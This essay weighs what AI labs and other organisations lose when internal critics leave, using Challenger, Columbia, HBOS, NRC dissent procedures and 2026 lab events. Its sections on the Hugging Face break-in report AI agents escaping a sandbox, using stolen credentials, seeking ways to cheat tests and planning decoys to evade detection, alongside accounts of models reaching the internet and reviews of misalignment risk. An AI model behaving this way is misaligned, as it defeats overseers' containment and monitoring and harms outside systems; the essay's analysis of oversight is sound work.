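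The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the written advice against launching, the engineers' continuing opposition, or the recent problems with the joint. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It made that judgment after seven people had died, when few people would admit they would have taken the risk. Still, the finding suggests that the engineers' argument failed to reach the top of NASA, rather than that it was too weak to persuade anyone there.

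The managers' judgment had also been getting worse for years. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA and Thiokol at first didn't see that the joint was faulty. Once they knew, they didn't repair it, and in the end they came to regard the danger as tolerable. As the problems became more frequent and severe, NASA played them down in its briefings for managers.

On 16 January 2003, about 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage from military satellites or telescopes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), whose account of the flight Spaceflight Now reproduced, engineers and managers asked for pictures three separate times, and NASA missed at least eight opportunities that might have revealed the damage. NASA never got the pictures. Columbia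 broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

At a meeting during the flight, the mission manager, Linda Ham, asked who had requested the pictures. She says nobody answered. The chief structural engineer, Alan Rocha, had wanted them but apparently didn't speak up, and later told reporters he regretted it, according to CBS News. The management team unanimously accepted a hurried analysis that found the foam had at worst damaged some tiles, according to transcripts published by NASA. Ham asked only a few questions about it, Spaceflight Now reports.

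Columbia is a less simple case of managers overriding a critic because Rocha stayed silent at that meeting, and the managers may have seen no disagreement to override. People whose job was to object didn't do so in his place. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the shuttle programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

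In both cases the people with doubts still worked on the programme, and some of them had judged the danger correctly. But their concerns either didn't reach the people who could stop the launch or reached them as a request that nobody explained. NASA later gave such disagreements a formal route to senior managers. For an AI lab, keeping a critic on the staff doesn't guarantee that she will affect a release, but losing her could still do harm. If the worried engineers had left Thiokol in 1985, there might have been no written advice for the managers to reverse.

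Even when an organization does what a critic asks, it may be too late to prevent the harm. According to Furniss, the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress during the investigation that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome for Columbia.

### Warnings that nobody investigates

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, and investigators who search a large organisation's files for warnings usually find some. When a critic objects and nothing goes wrong, nobody investigates whether managers were right to ignore her. Collections of famous cases may therefore make critics look more perceptive than they are.

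Suppose that an agency makes 1,000 risky decisions, and ten end in disaster. The table compares two sets of critics it might employ.

| | Selective critics | Critics who object to most things |
|---|---|---|
| Objections before the 10 disasters | 8 | 8 |
| Objections before the 990 safe decisions | 99 | 792 |
| Chance of disaster when they object | 7.5% | 1% |

Objections from the selective critics are useful because the chance of disaster is 7.5% when they object, compared with 1% overall. When the other critics object, the chance is still 1%, so the agency learns nothing from their objections. But an inquiry that looked only at the ten disasters would find in both cases that critics had warned about eight of them.

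Even the selective critics are wrong 99 times out of 107. A manager who overruled them every time would nearly always seem to have been right, and would probably grow more confident about overruling them. Doing so would still be a mistake if a disaster did more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless delay (99 ÷ 8), and losing a shuttle does far more harm than that.

NASA and Thiokol made the same error with their own data. When managers considered whether cold damaged the O-rings, they compared only the flights on which damage had occurred. Some of that damage had happened in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights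 would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that the engineers' case was much stronger than it looked on the night.

A fair test of critics would likewise have to start with decisions rather than disasters. Someone would need to record every objection before the outcome was known, along with the critic's confidence and whether managers acted on the objection. Objections that managers accept are the hardest to score. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, Challenger would probably have flown safely, and the engineers might have looked too cautious. Only a separate test of the seals in the cold could have shown that the engineers were right.

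To measure what an organisation loses when critics leave, researchers would also need critics who left for reasons unrelated to the dispute, such as illness or retirement at a fixed age. They could then compare the organisations those critics left with similar ones whose critics stayed. Moore and Smith don't fit this design, because the same attitude to risk could have both driven them out and caused the losses. Ellis fits better because he retired, but he is only one person, and HBOS brought him back as finance director in 2007.

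Ellul and Yerramilli avoid the worst of the sampling problem by including banks that came through the crisis well. But they chose their banks from the largest at the end of 2007, which leaves out any that had collapsed or been sold before then. They also didn't count objections, so their study can't show how often risk officers were wrong.

### How labs differ from banks and shuttles

Banks and shuttles produce feedback much faster than catastrophic AI risk does. The worst 5% of trading days come to about 13 days a year, so everyone can observe a bank's "tail risk" every year. Engineers could inspect the shuttle's boosters after each flight and see whether hot gas had reached the seals. Labs get similar feedback about smaller failures, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during testing. But they have nothing to compare their estimates of the largest harms with, so a lab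 that had lost its best critics might keep looking competent for even longer than HBOS did.

Banks also have regulators with strong powers. At HBOS, the FSA had required extra capital, commissioned an outside review of the bank's risk management and delayed the appointment of the first risk director while KPMG investigated. Such powers seem to affect how much risk banks take. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, found that large American banks became riskier, and more profitable, after a 2018 law relaxed their supervision.

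Labs face newer and less demanding regulation than banks, and it isn't clear whether this makes their internal critics matter more or less. They may matter more because fewer outsiders can catch a mistake. But a bank's risk officer can tell her colleagues that the regulator will object, which may explain part of the influence that Ellul and Yerramilli measured. A lab's critic more often has to persuade people with her arguments alone.

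Past data are also scarcer at a lab. Thiokol's engineers could point to 24 earlier flights of much the same design, and banks have decades of records on which borrowers default. Such records can still mislead. The FCA and PRA note that models which forecast loan losses from past experience may understate them if the recent past has seemed fairly benign, as it had before 2008. But a lab may release a new AI model every few months, with abilities the previous one lacked, so the record of earlier models is a weaker guide to the next. Its staff have to rely more on judgment, so a good critic can contribute more, but it is also harder for her colleagues to tell that her judgment is good.

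## What the record of the AI labs shows

Employees worried about AI risk have been leaving frontier labs since 2020. Outsiders know a good deal about who left and why, but much less about what happened to the labs' risk estimates afterwards.

### OpenAI's early departures

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. The company said that it supported the move and that the group's new project would probably focus more on research and less on products. In 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

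OpenAI lost several people at once who could have backed one another in later arguments, and dissenters in Smith's experiment held out much better in pairs. OpenAI also gained a competitor. If Benton is right that competition pushes labs to spend too little on safety, the new competitor may have changed OpenAI's later decisions more than the loss of their objections did.

The next large loss came in May 2024, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the same week and OpenAI dissolved the team. The team had studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Sutskever, who was also chief scientist, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite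 some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

At least seven safety researchers left OpenAI in the six months to May 2024, and some may have held back criticism. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign and gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. After the agreements became public, Altman promised to fix the problem. Because of these agreements, a friendly farewell from that period is poor evidence that the person leaving agreed with the company.

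OpenAI had dismissed one of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays his account that he received an official warning for sharing a memo he had written about security with the board after a major security incident. He says OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal. Outsiders can't settle this dispute because neither account includes the documents that would decide it.

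The departures also led OpenAI to form a Safety and Security Committee within weeks. The committee included many of its board members, and VentureBeat described it as the company's attempt to address the concerns. OpenAI announced it alongside the news that it had begun training its next frontier model. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, this formal structure became more important and less transparent as most of the safety-focused leaders left or moved to other work. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI had reassigned, was at one point the only person in a safety role there with any real power. That is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the earlier point that reassigning critics can remove their influence with little outside notice.

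Nobody can say whether OpenAI's estimates got worse after May 2024, because outsiders weren't regularly reviewing them. A critic who leaves one lab may also join another. Leike went to Anthropic, where he was still taking part in arguments about risk in 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a memo first written for Anthropic's staff, Evan Hubinger thanks Leike and 18 others for discussing or commenting on it. Hubinger thought that current models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones.

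### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was a capabilities researcher, so judging the danger of Anthropic's models wasn't his job. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

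Two senior safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon within two days. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct about how seriously staff took the danger of extinction, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

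Coxon's resignation is therefore a poor test of what a lab loses when a dissenter leaves, because Anthropic kept people who knew more than he did about its safety work and were willing to say much the same under their own names. If Marks is right about the senior staff, Coxon's view of the size of the danger wasn't a minority one, though his decision to leave was.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on risk judgment, because Robinson led the writing of the company's safety reports. Digital Market Reports reported in October 2026 that Robinson had quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's successor will have to learn which evaluators tend to be overconfident and which caveats tend to disappear between drafts, and little of that is likely to be written down. Comparing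 OpenAI's safety reports from before and after October could show whether they got worse, but several reports from each period would be needed to distinguish a decline from ordinary variation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get in, then looked for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI took several days to notice, according to a letter from members of Congress (Casar's office, 2026).

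Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) said investigators had learned by early September that the agents had made a message board to coordinate, and had looked for security flaws in other systems and ways to cheat on performance tests. By his account, the agents also discussed how to avoid detection and planned for some of them to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys so that the others could continue.

OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had set the terms of the inquiry and supplied data from only one week. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been using the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about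 the site by June. If they are right, the company had a warning about its containment at least three weeks before it told the public anything. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally.

Casar later wrote that OpenAI's answers to Congress revealed significant security errors, including improper sandboxing (failure to seal off the environment where a model runs). He complained that OpenAI still hadn't released the logs.

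This is the clearest known case of a lab misjudging its own model, because Pachocki has said that the company underestimated what the model could do. It happened while OpenAI still employed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers it dismissed that autumn. Employing good critics didn't prevent the mistake, though they may never have seen the mistaken estimate.

On 3 September OpenAI released the model Astra and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Labs do much of their monitoring by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Blumenthal wrote that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face inquiry, warned that Astra's design could make such investigations harder. He cited a public post by Korbak for the disclosure about Astra. The post may only have repeated what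 OpenAI had already published, and it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed Korbak a few weeks later.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the three dismissals on 1 October. A week later the researchers published a four-page letter and gave their own explanations on social media. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents those explanations alongside the company's.

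| | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Investigated the Hugging Face incident and was METR's technical contact | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this orally, not in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team and one of two leads on safety cases | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it |
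| Balesni | Investigated the Hugging Face incident and worked with other companies on keeping AI monitorable | He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests | He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |

OpenAI said it fired the researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

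In their letter, the three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to *The Information*, a technology publication that ran an article on the subject on 1 September. They say that abrupt dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", and that the company's statements about them since then have left current employees afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI now hosts embedded assessors, so it has not ended outside access.

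The two versions of events are easier to reconcile than either side suggests. Wang could have broken a rule by opening the email, even if the company would normally have dealt with that by closing the account. Korbak could have told METR more than a policy allowed while honestly believing he was doing his job. Whether OpenAI treated them as critics depends on how it treats other employees who do the same things, which it hasn't disclosed. It also hasn't disclosed which policies they broke, what the information was, who received it, or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

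There is also little evidence for the chilling effect. The three were outside the company when they described their former colleagues' fears, and the colleagues who contacted them may have been the most frightened. Wang drew the broadest conclusion, that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. Employees might reasonably believe this even if it is false, because OpenAI has given them so little information to rule it out.

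### What METR found at Anthropic

AI labs have no measure of risk judgment equivalent to a bank's losses, so the best available measure is how far a lab's judgment differs from that of outsiders who have seen the same evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments four times in 2026, the longest such series for any lab.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in some places.

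In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested partly on an employee survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low. An internal reader could have caught the miscounted answer, but apparently nobody did.

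Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. According to Webull, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support a "very low" misalignment rating, but chose the higher one because recent incidents had made it less certain.

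In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

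Both sides arrived at the same rating, but their disagreement affects what to expect from later models. If good training made this model safe, it may make the next one safe too. But if this model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the estimate will be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic's methods might not detect the change.

#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

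The sharpest disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other labs.

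In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the unpublished version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

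The range was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so METR and Anthropic hardly disagreed about the size of the acceleration, only about how to describe it. Anthropic's private figures put the chance that the acceleration exceeded 2 at somewhat less than even, but a reader of the public version would have thought it much smaller. The company's staff had apparently judged the matter about as well as METR did, but whoever prepared the public version left out their caution. To prevent this, a critic would have needed a say in the published wording as well as the estimate.

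The wording had consequences because of Anthropic's thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

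Preparing transcripts for METR also led Anthropic to correct its count of its own accidents, without METR having to argue for a correction. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In an earlier letter, Anthropic had told Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has accepted that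 the company could have handled the letter better.

All these mistakes predate the departures that people were arguing about in the autumn. METR's October and November reviews came out after Coxon and Zarkesh had left, but they assessed a report that Anthropic had published while both men still worked there. The reviews show that a lab can miscount a survey or overlook an incident for seven months even with most of its worried employees in place. This somewhat supports the view that internal critics change little. But Anthropic's private estimates held up better than its public wording, and it raised its misalignment rating when its own arguments didn't require it to. Both are what one would expect if the critics were doing some good.

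#### How far METR can serve as a yardstick

METR can be wrong too, and in the same direction as Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR's staff from auditing the lab. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR is another such tie. If the two organisations share assumptions, their agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence. Their disagreements deserve more weight, because friends have reasons to avoid disagreeing.

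METR's access also changed between reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they called relatively lightweight, only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. For the November assessment METR saw far more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A reviewer who sees more will usually find more to criticise, so the harsher tone over the year doesn't show that Anthropic's judgment was deteriorating.

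### What OpenAI did

No one has published a comparable series of reviews for OpenAI. Outsiders can see some of its decisions. These are weaker evidence of its risk estimates than such reviews would be, but the order of events in 2026 is informative.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| 18 August | It announces a pause in some frontier training |
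| 28 August | It begins to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |
| 20 September | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | It publishes guidelines for safety cases |
| 1 October | The pause ends, and the press reports the three dismissals |
| 18 November | It describes new controls on training |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the break-in, and early evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The list of affected models grew in September after another accident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

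OpenAI then tightened its rules. In the guidelines of 28 September, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November it said it now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development").

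OpenAI halted its most valuable work for eleven days, which a company that had stopped caring about danger would not do. These steps count against the bleakest interpretation of the dismissals and against the idea that competition decides everything. They are weaker evidence of good risk judgment, because OpenAI took them after accidents it had failed to foresee. In August it had promised to secure its research environments, yet within five weeks a research model got onto the internet. Either the improvements weren't finished or OpenAI had overestimated how well they would work.

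The dates also limit what the record can show about the three researchers. OpenAI began both pauses while they still worked there. It published its guidelines on safety cases, an area Wang helped lead, in the same week that it dismissed them. Only the November announcement clearly came after the dismissals, and the company may have designed some of those controls before October. Readers could credit the pauses to critics like Korbak, or conclude that such critics are dispensable because reform continued after the three left.

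### Why the record can't isolate the effect of departures

People often leave because a lab's judgment already seems bad to them. Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for quite some time and that his team was already short of computing power when he resigned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common sequence at technology companies, in which executives favour a safety team for a while, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some of the team's members speak out, and the company disbands the team in a reorganisation and says that its work is now everyone's responsibility. If this sequence is typical, a lab will look careless after its critics leave, but it was already careless and would have remained so if they had stayed.

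Public departures can also make a lab more careful, which would hide any harm they do. OpenAI created its board committee soon after Leike and Sutskever left. In September 2026, Altman told his staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this with resignations, warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about rogue agents. But OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan, so a slower pace may have suited it anyway.

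Much else changed at the same time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports, so its ratings aren't fully comparable from one report to the next. Over about a year it also dropped its promise to slow down alone and made deals for $500 billion of computing power, both of which appear on a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public. The models also kept improving, faster than before if METR is right. Each risk report is harder to write than the last because the models are less familiar, and estimates could get worse for that reason alone.

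Comparing two labs can partly separate the effect of departures from other causes. Suppose an outside reviewer measures the gap between her own risk estimate and each lab's. One lab loses three critics over the summer, and its gap grows from 1 percentage point to 4. A second lab loses nobody, but its gap still grows from 1 point to 3 because new models at both labs are harder to judge. The comparison suggests that the departures account for only 1 point of the first lab's 3-point increase.

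Even that single comparison could mislead. If the first lab's leaders had stopped listening before the critics left, the departures themselves may have done no harm. If the departures embarrassed the lab into hiring better reviewers, those reviewers may have offset some of the harm, so the comparison would understate it. If the critics joined the second lab, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, the comparison counts them twice, as a loss to the first lab and a gain to the second.

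Secrecy makes these problems worse because outsiders almost never see a first draft, so they can't tell whether an objection changed it. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list any recommendations from its safety committee that the company or the board had rejected or not carried out. That list would show how often a formal body dissents and what happens when it does, which would be much more useful to a researcher than any resignation letter.

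### Data that would help

A good start would be for the same evaluator to assess several labs on the same terms before and after a wave of departures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains the first assessment, which covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI months before the autumn departures. METR planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. With only four labs the comparison will be crude, but it would be the first in which some labs had lost more well-known critics than others between assessments.

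Labs could supply the rest of the evidence without publishing secrets about their models. An outside researcher would need dated drafts of each risk report, the estimate in each draft, the objections staff raised, and what the drafters did about them. If the number of objections at OpenAI fell after 1 October by more than the three researchers used to contribute, that would be the first direct evidence of a chilling effect at a lab. If the number stayed the same and the estimates kept changing in response to objections, the company would have a good answer to the letter.

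Parental leave could provide absences unrelated to any dispute, which the HBOS case lacked. A four-month leave could cover the whole drafting of an Anthropic Risk Report, so a researcher could compare the reports a known critic worked on with those she missed. The researcher would need many such leaves to learn much, and this method can't measure fear among staff.

Finally, labs could forecast events that are common enough to check. Before each quarter, everyone who reviews risk could write down the chance that a research model will reach the internet, that an outside evaluator will find an incident the lab had missed, or that a model will cross a given threshold. After a year or two, the lab could see who had been too relaxed or too worried, and whether the group's forecasts got worse when particular people left. People who predict these events well may be no better than others at predicting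 catastrophes, which are rarer and much more severe. But if OpenAI's reviewers had made such forecasts since the spring, the company could already compare their forecasts from before and after the dismissals.

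## Ways to protect disagreement inside a lab

Ines might hear her colleagues' figures first and decide not to give her own, keep quiet because she needs the job, or raise her objection with someone who has no duty to reply. Organisations have tried to prevent all three problems. It helps to judge their efforts by whether people keep voicing disagreement that they really hold, and whether someone with the power to change the estimate has to answer it.

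### Recording views before people converge

A lab can ask every reviewer to write down a risk estimate before the group discusses the risk. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tried something similar in 1955 with a version of Asch's line task. Students who wrote down their answers before hearing the others' were much less likely to go along with a wrong majority, even when they knew nobody would read what they had written.

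Writing a view down helps a person hold on to it but doesn't make anyone else examine it. In the pilot experiment, every student recorded a preference before the discussion, but groups that agreed on a wrong candidate still rarely found the right one.

Private estimates may be most useful to a lab when compared with what reviewers say aloud. Suppose ten reviewers privately put a risk above 5%, but four of them support a figure of 2% at the meeting. The rate of hidden disagreement is then 40%. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, that rate helps determine whether a correct minority grows or disappears. If it rose to 60% in the months after a dismissal, the lab would have good evidence that the dismissal had discouraged reviewers from disagreeing openly.

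But nobody has to respond to a private estimate. The officer who approves the report can read seven estimates and simply use the median. A lab could fix this by requiring the officer to explain in writing why any estimate more than three times the final one is wrong.

Staff may also adjust what they say to suit the most senior person in the room, so some managers give their own view last. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions than groups whose leaders encouraged participation. Speaking last is easy, but it helps only if people don't already know what the leader wants. If the chief executive has announced a release date, staff who draft estimates can guess which ones would be welcome.

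In the stepladder technique, two people start the discussion and the others join one at a time, each giving an opinion on arrival. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021) added a step in which the people already in the room summarised the discussion before each newcomer came in.

Groups of four German students had 25 minutes to write a joint statement on whether the state should make people on welfare benefits work in return, for instance by shovelling snow. In some groups the members agreed from the start, in others they disagreed, and both kinds of group discussed the question freely. In a third set of groups, two students who agreed talked for seven minutes and summed up their discussion. A third student, who disagreed with them, then joined, and the fourth joined after another seven minutes and another summary.

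Coders who didn't know which group had written each statement scored the statements from 1 to 7. A statement scored 1 if it treated only one way of looking at the question as legitimate, 3 if it treated several as legitimate, and 5 if it also explained how they were related.

| Groups of four (12 of each) | Average score | Groups that beat their own best member |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, free discussion | 2.33 | 2 |
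| Disagreed, free discussion | 3.00 | 2 |
| Disagreed, joined one at a time with summaries | 3.75 | 8 |

The last column compares each joint statement with the best one any member had written alone in five minutes beforehand. Students who worked alone for the full 25 minutes averaged 3.00, the same as the groups that disagreed and talked freely. When the researchers sorted these students into sets of four, the best score in each set averaged 3.92. A lab might therefore do as well by having four people write separately, if it could tell whose work was best.

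The rise across the three kinds of group is statistically significant (p = .003). The published averages and spreads suggest that neither increase from one kind of group to the next would be significant on its own (p is roughly .17 for the first and .13 for the second). Four earlier studies found benefits from the stepladder, and a fifth found none.

The question about welfare had no right answer, and people can recognise more sides of a question without becoming more accurate. A drafting group could explain well how some colleagues reached 2% and others 8%, and still choose the wrong figure. The researchers also picked newcomers who disagreed, and never tried the procedure on groups that agreed. The procedure may help a lab make better use of the critics it still has, but there is no evidence that it makes up for losing them.

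### Giving an objection a formal path

The officers who approve a risk report may not attend the drafters' discussions, so an objection also needs a way to reach them. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, reviewed the official dissent channels of six American government agencies for POGO, a watchdog group. Some channels only inform leaders of a disagreement. Others, mostly at agencies where the disputes are technical, require someone to investigate it and reach a conclusion. A lab would want the second kind for a dispute like Ines's, because colleagues can check whether a test was too short.

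#### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear reactor safety, has one of the most thoroughly studied systems for handling staff disagreement. Staff can refuse to concur with a draft document. Once the agency has taken a position, they can file a differing professional opinion. A panel, usually of three, reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the person who filed it can appeal. An NRC directive from before this year's reforms allowed such opinions on any established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission, so staff didn't have to allege that anyone had broken a rule. A similar procedure at a lab could handle a dispute over whether a risk is 2% or 8%.

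Few staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its process for filing differing professional opinions. They filed 28 in the decade after 2004, according to NRC (2014), while the agency made hundreds or thousands of decisions every year. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award.

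These answers are encouraging, but disagreement can add value to a decision without changing it. The survey also left out everyone who had since quit, and the unhappiest filers are the most likely to have quit.

The agency's own study of reprisals, included in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), is less encouraging. The figures on filers are blacked out because so few people had filed that the numbers might identify them. Some filers said that they had received lower appraisals, that managers had reassigned them or that colleagues had shunned them. The inspector general confirmed that several people's ratings fell immediately after they refused to concur, but could not show that the refusal was the reason.

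An unredacted copy later became public. According to Utility Dive, everyone who answered the 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* notes that "everyone" could be a single person. The group, which campaigns on nuclear safety, also describes in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* a risk analyst who had warned about flooding at one plant and an inspector who had disputed another plant's readiness for earthquakes. By the group's account, the agency investigated both repeatedly without finding wrongdoing, and both employees' careers suffered.

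*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. Filers mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who decided the cases mostly thought they took too much effort.

This year's reforms mainly address the managers' complaint. The agency used to aim to settle a differing professional opinion in 135 business days, but sometimes missed that target. The new target is 11 to 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency first ranks each objection by its importance for safety, and the reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish.

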